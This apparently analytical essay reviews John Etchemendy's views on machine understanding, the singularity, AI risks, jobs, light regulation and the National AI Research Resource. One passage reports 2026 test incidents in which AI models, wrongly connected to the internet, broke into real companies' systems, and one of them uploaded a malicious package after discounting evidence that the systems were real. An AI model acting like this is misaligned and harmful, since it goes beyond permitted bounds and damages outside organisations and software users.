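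He had earlier taken a more open position on a closely related question, whether foundation models could understand language. With five others, he co-wrote the section on this question in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a long report from HAI's foundation models centre. The section is about models that learn only which symbols tend to occur together. From enough text, such a model can learn that "The sandwich contains peanut" probably continues with "butter and jelly", but it doesn't seem to learn what a sandwich is. Developers can also train it on images, sound and sensor readings, so that it learns to connect words with traces of the things they describe.

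Whether this could amount to understanding depends on what understanding is, and the six authors describe three views. Internalists think it means having the right concepts or other internal representations. Referentialists think it means being able to know what would make a sentence true. Pragmatists require only that the system is disposed to use language in the right way, whatever happens inside it. A pragmatist can therefore test for understanding by watching behaviour. On the other two views, behavioural tests are never enough, because an unsophisticated system might pass them, so researchers also have to examine the model's internal workings.

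The six authors also considered a well-known argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagine a creature that intercepts messages between two people and learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of them. The creature has never encountered the things these people talk about, so sooner or later a conversation will show that it doesn't understand. The six authors accepted this for a creature with access only to text, but thought that images, sound and sensor readings might remove the obstacle in principle. They concluded that scepticism about future models "may be premature", because although it was far from obvious that such models could achieve understanding, they saw no definitive reason to think it impossible.

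This does not flatly contradict what Etchemendy told Robinson. He wrote the section with five others, and in a footnote they left aside whether understanding requires consciousness. But the worry in 2021 was that the model might lack information, which more varied training data could supply, whereas in 2024 he worried that AI lacks biological desires and goals, which no amount of data would supply. Biology doesn't come up in any of the three views of understanding. To hold both positions, Etchemendy would have to say that a machine might understand a sentence without having a genuine thought. That makes sense if genuine thought includes conscious experience, but he didn't say so in the interview.

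The 2021 section also casts doubt on the TIME essay's remark about probable completions. According to the section, learning to predict symbols does not rule out understanding, because a model might learn a great deal about the world in order to predict well. By the same reasoning, predicting words does not show that an LLM feels nothing.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) argues for pragmatism over internalism and referentialism, on the grounds that the other two are too ill-defined to apply rigorously. A pragmatist would treat what AI systems can now do with language as direct evidence that they understand it, while an internalist or referentialist would treat those abilities as only a partial guide.

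### Self-improvement and the evidence of 2026

In the same interview, Robinson brought up Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which dates the singularity to 2045. Etchemendy called the date "insane". Li defended Kurzweil, suggesting he meant a turning point in the technology's power to disrupt society, but Etchemendy thought this was too generous. He took the singularity to be the point at which an AI system can improve itself and does so repeatedly until it becomes superintelligent, and he said, "I deny that."

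By December 2026, AI was writing most of the leading AI laboratories' code, doing a growing share of their research and proving major theorems. So AI systems are already helping to build their successors, which is the beginning of the cycle that Etchemendy described. People still do part of the work, and nobody has shown that the improvements will continue until they produce a superintelligence, so Etchemendy could be right that this will never happen. But Kurzweil's date of 2045 is 19 years away, and it is hard to see how Etchemendy could still call it insane.

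The evidence also weakens his reason for denying the singularity. Even if AI captures only the information-processing part of what people do, that part is enough to solve problems that human mathematicians had been unable to solve, and it may be enough for AI research. Self-improvement doesn't seem to need biological desires either. AlphaGo didn't need to want to win, because its designers had trained it to play for a win. Developers can likewise give a system the goal of improving AI.

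None of this tests his claim about consciousness. VanRullen (2025) argues in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* that people often confuse consciousness with intelligence, although the two are distinct in theory and in practice. A system might write the same proof whether or not it felt anything, so we can't tell from the proof whether it did. Someone who thinks only living things are conscious can accept everything AI achieved in 2026 without changing their mind.

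The TIME essay makes this separation harder by calling sentience "one of the essential characteristics of general intelligence". Li and Etchemendy use Deep Blue to illustrate what a narrow system lacks, since it would have kept playing chess if the room had caught fire. But a program connected to a smoke alarm could stop the game without feeling afraid. They also say that human intelligence is only "general enough to get done what we want to get done" in most environments. By that practical standard, an AI system could be generally intelligent without being sentient. If they instead mean that sentience is part of the definition of general intelligence, no achievement could show that an AI system is generally intelligent, and their claim is not a prediction about what AI will be able to do.

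Etchemendy does not seem to have published anything on machine minds since the TIME essay, so it is unclear whether the progress of the past two years has changed his view.

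## What dangers does he see in AI, and what should government do?

Etchemendy doesn't think AI systems have desires of their own, so he sees the danger mainly in what people do with them. In the 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, Robinson read him a warning from Henry Kissinger that nobody could tell what would happen when Chinese and American AI fighter planes met in battle. Etchemendy answered that the people who build and use AI have to be vigilant about what they use it for and whether it does what they intend.

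He and Li had made a similar argument five years earlier in Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* (2019). They wrote that AI gave people many things to worry about, but that "the Terminator isn't one of them". Their concerns included lost jobs, biased decisions in criminal justice and hiring, propaganda, deepfakes and threats to privacy. They thought the main danger was that most of the world, including the United States, was not ready to benefit from AI or to limit its harm.

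### The airliner and the AI agents

As an example of an automated system going wrong, Etchemendy cited a case much older than today's AI, in which a US warship shot down an Iranian passenger plane over the Persian Gulf. The ship was using Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can guide weapons against them. As he told it, the system had to be automated because people can't react fast enough, and it "did something that was horrible". He said this was "not different in kind from what you can do with AI".

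His account leaves out the crew's role. The USS Vincennes shot down the plane in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board, after its captain authorised the firing. The US military's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and showed the plane climbing while crew members were reporting that it was descending towards them. Because people misread the automated system under pressure, the case is a poor example of a machine doing something its users did not intend.

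The incidents of 2026 are better examples of that second danger. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

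These incidents support Etchemendy in one way, because they did not require a machine with feelings or a wish to take over. People set the tasks and made the configuration mistake, and the models then did things nobody wanted.

But the claim that the danger is no different in kind is harder to accept. Aegis had a few functions, all known to its designers. An AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, and in these tests the models also had to judge whether the systems they were attacking were real. If nobody could have programmed the behaviour, as Etchemendy himself said of AI, it is also hard to check in advance that the AI will do what people intended. Choosing a good use would not have helped either, since testing a model's hacking ability is a responsible use.

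Kissinger had also worried that the modern world has no dominant philosophy to guide AI. Etchemendy thought developers could manage without one, because most ethical traditions include something like the Golden Rule. That might be enough to rule out plainly cruel uses, but it helps less when people want incompatible things, such as more privacy and more surveillance of criminals.

### Jobs

Robinson cited a Goldman Sachs study that predicted AI could automate about two thirds of jobs in the United States and Europe, at least to some degree. Etchemendy emphasized that qualification, saying that a job consists of many tasks and AI takes over some of them. Robinson had found the study in a few seconds with an AI-enabled search, so AI had already automated part of his job.

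Robinson then described a program that had written a fairly funny comedy sketch in 15 seconds, and predicted that television shows would need far fewer writers. Etchemendy agreed that fewer people would work in jobs like that, but compared the change to the one in farming. By his figures, 80 or 90 per cent of Americans once worked on farms and 2 or 3 per cent do now, while the same land produces far more. He asked whether anyone's life was worse now than in the 1890s.

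This comparison is flawed because farm machinery could only do farm work, so people who left the land could find jobs in factories and offices that still needed them. But Li and Etchemendy called AI "a broad, general-purpose technology" in their 2023 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Why the US Needs a Moonshot Mentality for AI* (2023). Such a technology may be able to do many of the new jobs as well as the old ones. Li offered a partial answer in the interview, noting that audiences still love Studio Ghibli's hand-drawn films, even though computer graphics were far more advanced when the studio made them. Some artists may be able to make a living from that preference for human work, but most workers probably could not.

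The farming comparison also does little to explain who gets the money. Etchemendy's forecast in his 2019 article with Li was much more worrying than the one he gave Robinson. They warned that AI would bring more wealth and power to "the elite few" and poverty to most of the world unless countries shared its gains fairly.

### Light regulation, and companies that can't govern themselves

Etchemendy favoured "very light-handed and informed regulation" that would act as guardrails, and opposed heavy, top-down rules that stifle innovation. Robinson quoted Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm, who had accused the Biden administration of holding back AI with aggressive rules, and suggested that Li and Etchemendy wanted even more rules. Etchemendy denied this. He argued that governments can regulate a technology too early or too late. For example, the US government largely left the early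 internet alone, which he thought worked out well, but social media, which was supposed to give everyone a voice, "has not worked out exactly the way we wanted".

Social media developed on the internet under the same hands-off approach, so his examples show one policy that had both good and bad results. They suggest that AI needs some rules, but not which ones or how a government could tell when to introduce them. He did not name a specific rule that he would support.

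In their Wall Street Journal article, Li and Etchemendy mostly asked for money and access for public research, though one line that Robinson read out sounds tougher: "Big tech companies can't be left to govern themselves." They wanted Congress to invest more in the public sector and to pass the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the later name for their National Research Cloud. They argued that public-sector researchers urgently needed to replicate AI models and examine their inner workings, and that universities should take a leading part in testing them. Li told Robinson that they had been writing about policy, which she distinguished from regulation.

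On this reading, the article is consistent with what Etchemendy said in the interview. Companies would face few rules, but outsiders would check their work. However, outside testing restrains a company only if the company has to let testers in and act on what they find, and requiring that would take a rule. Robinson instead asked why anyone should trust universities to do the checking when only 36 per cent of Americans had much confidence in higher education. Li replied that universities produce public goods such as cures for cancer, and Robinson moved on before Etchemendy answered.

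### The campaign for a National Research Cloud

Etchemendy has been much more specific about what government should pay for. In October 2019 he and Li called for the federal government to invest at least $120 billion over ten years, with $7 billion a year for research, $3 billion for education and $2 billion for entrepreneurs. For comparison, they put the federal commitment to AI research for 2020 at nearly $1 billion. The research money would help pay for the National Research Cloud.

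HAI then organised a joint letter to the president and Congress, signed by the presidents and provosts of 22 universities. VentureBeat reported that they had sent it in 2019. But Li and Etchemendy, who were in a better position to know, wrote in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (March 2020) that they had decided to hold it back while universities dealt with the pandemic.

They published their own proposal instead, asking for a task force from government, universities and industry to plan the cloud. To show why academics needed it, they pointed out that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train its Meena chatbot, more than university researchers could afford for a single project. They also wanted the government to open up its data. With privacy protections, for example, researchers could use Medicare and veterans' health records to look for ways to improve care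 and reduce its cost. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li later estimated that the cloud would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year for ten years.

In June 2020, members of both parties introduced a bill to create the task force. Amazon's cloud business, Google, IBM and Nvidia backed the idea, as did non-profit groups such as Mozilla. Eric Schmidt also supported it as chair of a national commission on AI. The bill became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act. The task force's 12 members included Li but not Etchemendy.

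While the task force was at work, Stanford researchers Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan wrote a plan for it, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021). They explained their choices in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National Research Cloud* (2021). Companies' cloud services would be quicker to expand, but owning the machines is cheaper if researchers use them almost continuously, so the team recommended paying for both. Under the plan, researchers could easily get weather and farming data but would have to apply for riskier data, such as health records. As evidence of the value of open data, Ho cited the government's Landsat satellite images, which once cost about $600 each. The government made them free in 2008, and by one estimate they then produced $3 billion to $4 billion in economic benefits a year.

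### Would the cloud enrich the companies?

In October 2021 two research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, asked the task force to reconsider the plan. They objected that shared infrastructure, which was supposed to make access more democratic, would subsidise the technology giants that control it, according to FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. They also saw a conflict of interest, according to an NBC News report excerpted in Slashdot's *Should the US Fund a 'National Cloud' for AI Research*, because the national hub would probably run on cloud services sold by the companies promoting it.

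Google and IBM employees answered, in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*, that no company would have a monopoly if the government used several providers. This doesn't meet the objection, since public money could still go to a few large companies. The Stanford plan's proposal for public machines alongside commercial ones was a better answer, though some money would still have gone to the companies at first.

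The concern remained when the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. Sarah Myers West of AI Now was still sceptical of its aims that April, in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). Companies donated a good deal to the pilot. NSF lists $30 million of support from Nvidia, including $24 million in computing, and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million of credits for research on safety and social effects. So the pilot was not simply a subsidy to industry. But a researcher who builds a project on one company's donated credits may have to stay with that company when the credits run out, so the critics' worry about dependence still applies.

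### What NAIRR provides in 2026

NAIRR offers researchers and teachers computing time, datasets, existing AI models and training. According to NSF, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026. NSF was then setting up a permanent operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) puts the award for the centre at $35 million over five years.

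That is $7 million a year, a thousandth of what Li and Etchemendy had wanted the government to spend annually on AI research. The full cost of NAIRR is higher, because the centre coordinates computing that other agencies and companies supply, but it is still far less than the leading companies spend. Anthropic alone has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That is more than 10,000 times the operations award and the Nvidia and Microsoft contributions combined. The commitments run over several years and the NAIRR total leaves out time on federal supercomputers, but no reasonable allowance for either would close the gap.

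Leading models already cost far more than Meena. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, put the training cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at almost $200 million and found that companies had over 1,000 times as much computing power as universities. In Stanford University's *Legislation bolsters public AI research efforts* (2023), Etchemendy had warned that the lack of resources left the frontier of AI "exclusively in the hands of the most resourced" and could draw researchers out of universities. NAIRR helps academics study and adapt AI models, including at institutions that could never have bought the equipment, but it does not let them build systems that rival the companies' best, so the same companies remain at the frontier.

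### Particle accelerators and the charge of self-interest

Etchemendy's main argument for public money is that AI, like high-energy physics before it, now needs equipment too expensive for a single university. High-energy physicists could once work with a small accelerator in their own office, he told Robinson. As their experiments needed higher energies, the equipment outgrew any one university's budget, so the federal government paid for shared machines such as the Stanford Linear Accelerator and Fermilab.

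One important difference is that companies were not racing to build giant accelerators for profit, so without governments there would have been no machines. Companies are already spending huge sums on AI, and a taxpayer might reasonably ask what public money would add. A public AI laboratory would also have to compete with those companies for chips and staff, and its chips would go out of date quickly. The comparison doesn't fit NAIRR very well either, because an accelerator concentrates money in one cutting-edge machine, while NAIRR divides its resources among hundreds of projects.

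Cruz and Gramm had accused supporters of Biden's AI policy of seeking special favours from government, and Robinson asked why this didn't describe Etchemendy and Li, two well-paid professors at a university with an endowment of tens of billions of dollars. Etchemendy replied that President Truman had set up the NSF on the advice of the engineer Vannevar Bush. He argued that companies are better at developing products they can sell within a few years, while university scientists can follow their curiosity without worrying about when it will pay. He credited this arrangement with America's lead in technology, and added that he and Li were not asking for higher faculty salaries.

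The point about salaries is a weak defence, because universities also gain from bigger research budgets and more prestige. The argument about public benefit is stronger, as long as academics would use the money for work that companies neglect. It also helps that Stanford needs a national cloud less than most universities do. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021) placed "the Stanfords" with Google and Microsoft among those who could already afford advanced AI research. Poorer colleges would gain more, although a large national laboratory on the accelerator model might well end up at a place like Stanford.

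### The response to the White House

By late 2025, Etchemendy was asking for more than computing time. In Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), he, Landay, Li and Manning complained that corporate laboratories had stopped sharing much of their research. They also thought universities lacked the software engineers, computing and data to train students to work on large models.

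On 26 December 2025 he and seven others turned these complaints into requests to the White House science office, which had asked for ideas on strengthening American research. He signed as Denning Co-Director, so he still held that post then. In Stanford HAI's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), the eight called NAIRR "an essential first step" and asked the government to write it into law and fund it fully. They also asked for dedicated laboratories, modeled on Stanford's accelerator laboratory, where teams of scientists and software engineers from universities, government and industry would work together. Such laboratories are much closer to the physics comparison than NAIRR is. The eight gave no price for them, unlike Li and Etchemendy in 2019.

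Their other request was for more open research. They suggested that when the government pays for AI development, it should require the software and datasets to be freely available. There was good historical evidence for this, since AI researchers have built on open work such as the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. But they did not discuss misuse. Etchemendy told Robinson that the danger lies in how people choose to use AI. If so, publishing a powerful system gives many more people that choice. Open release does more good than harm for most academic software and data, but it is harder to justify for the kind of frontier models that the eight wanted these laboratories to develop.
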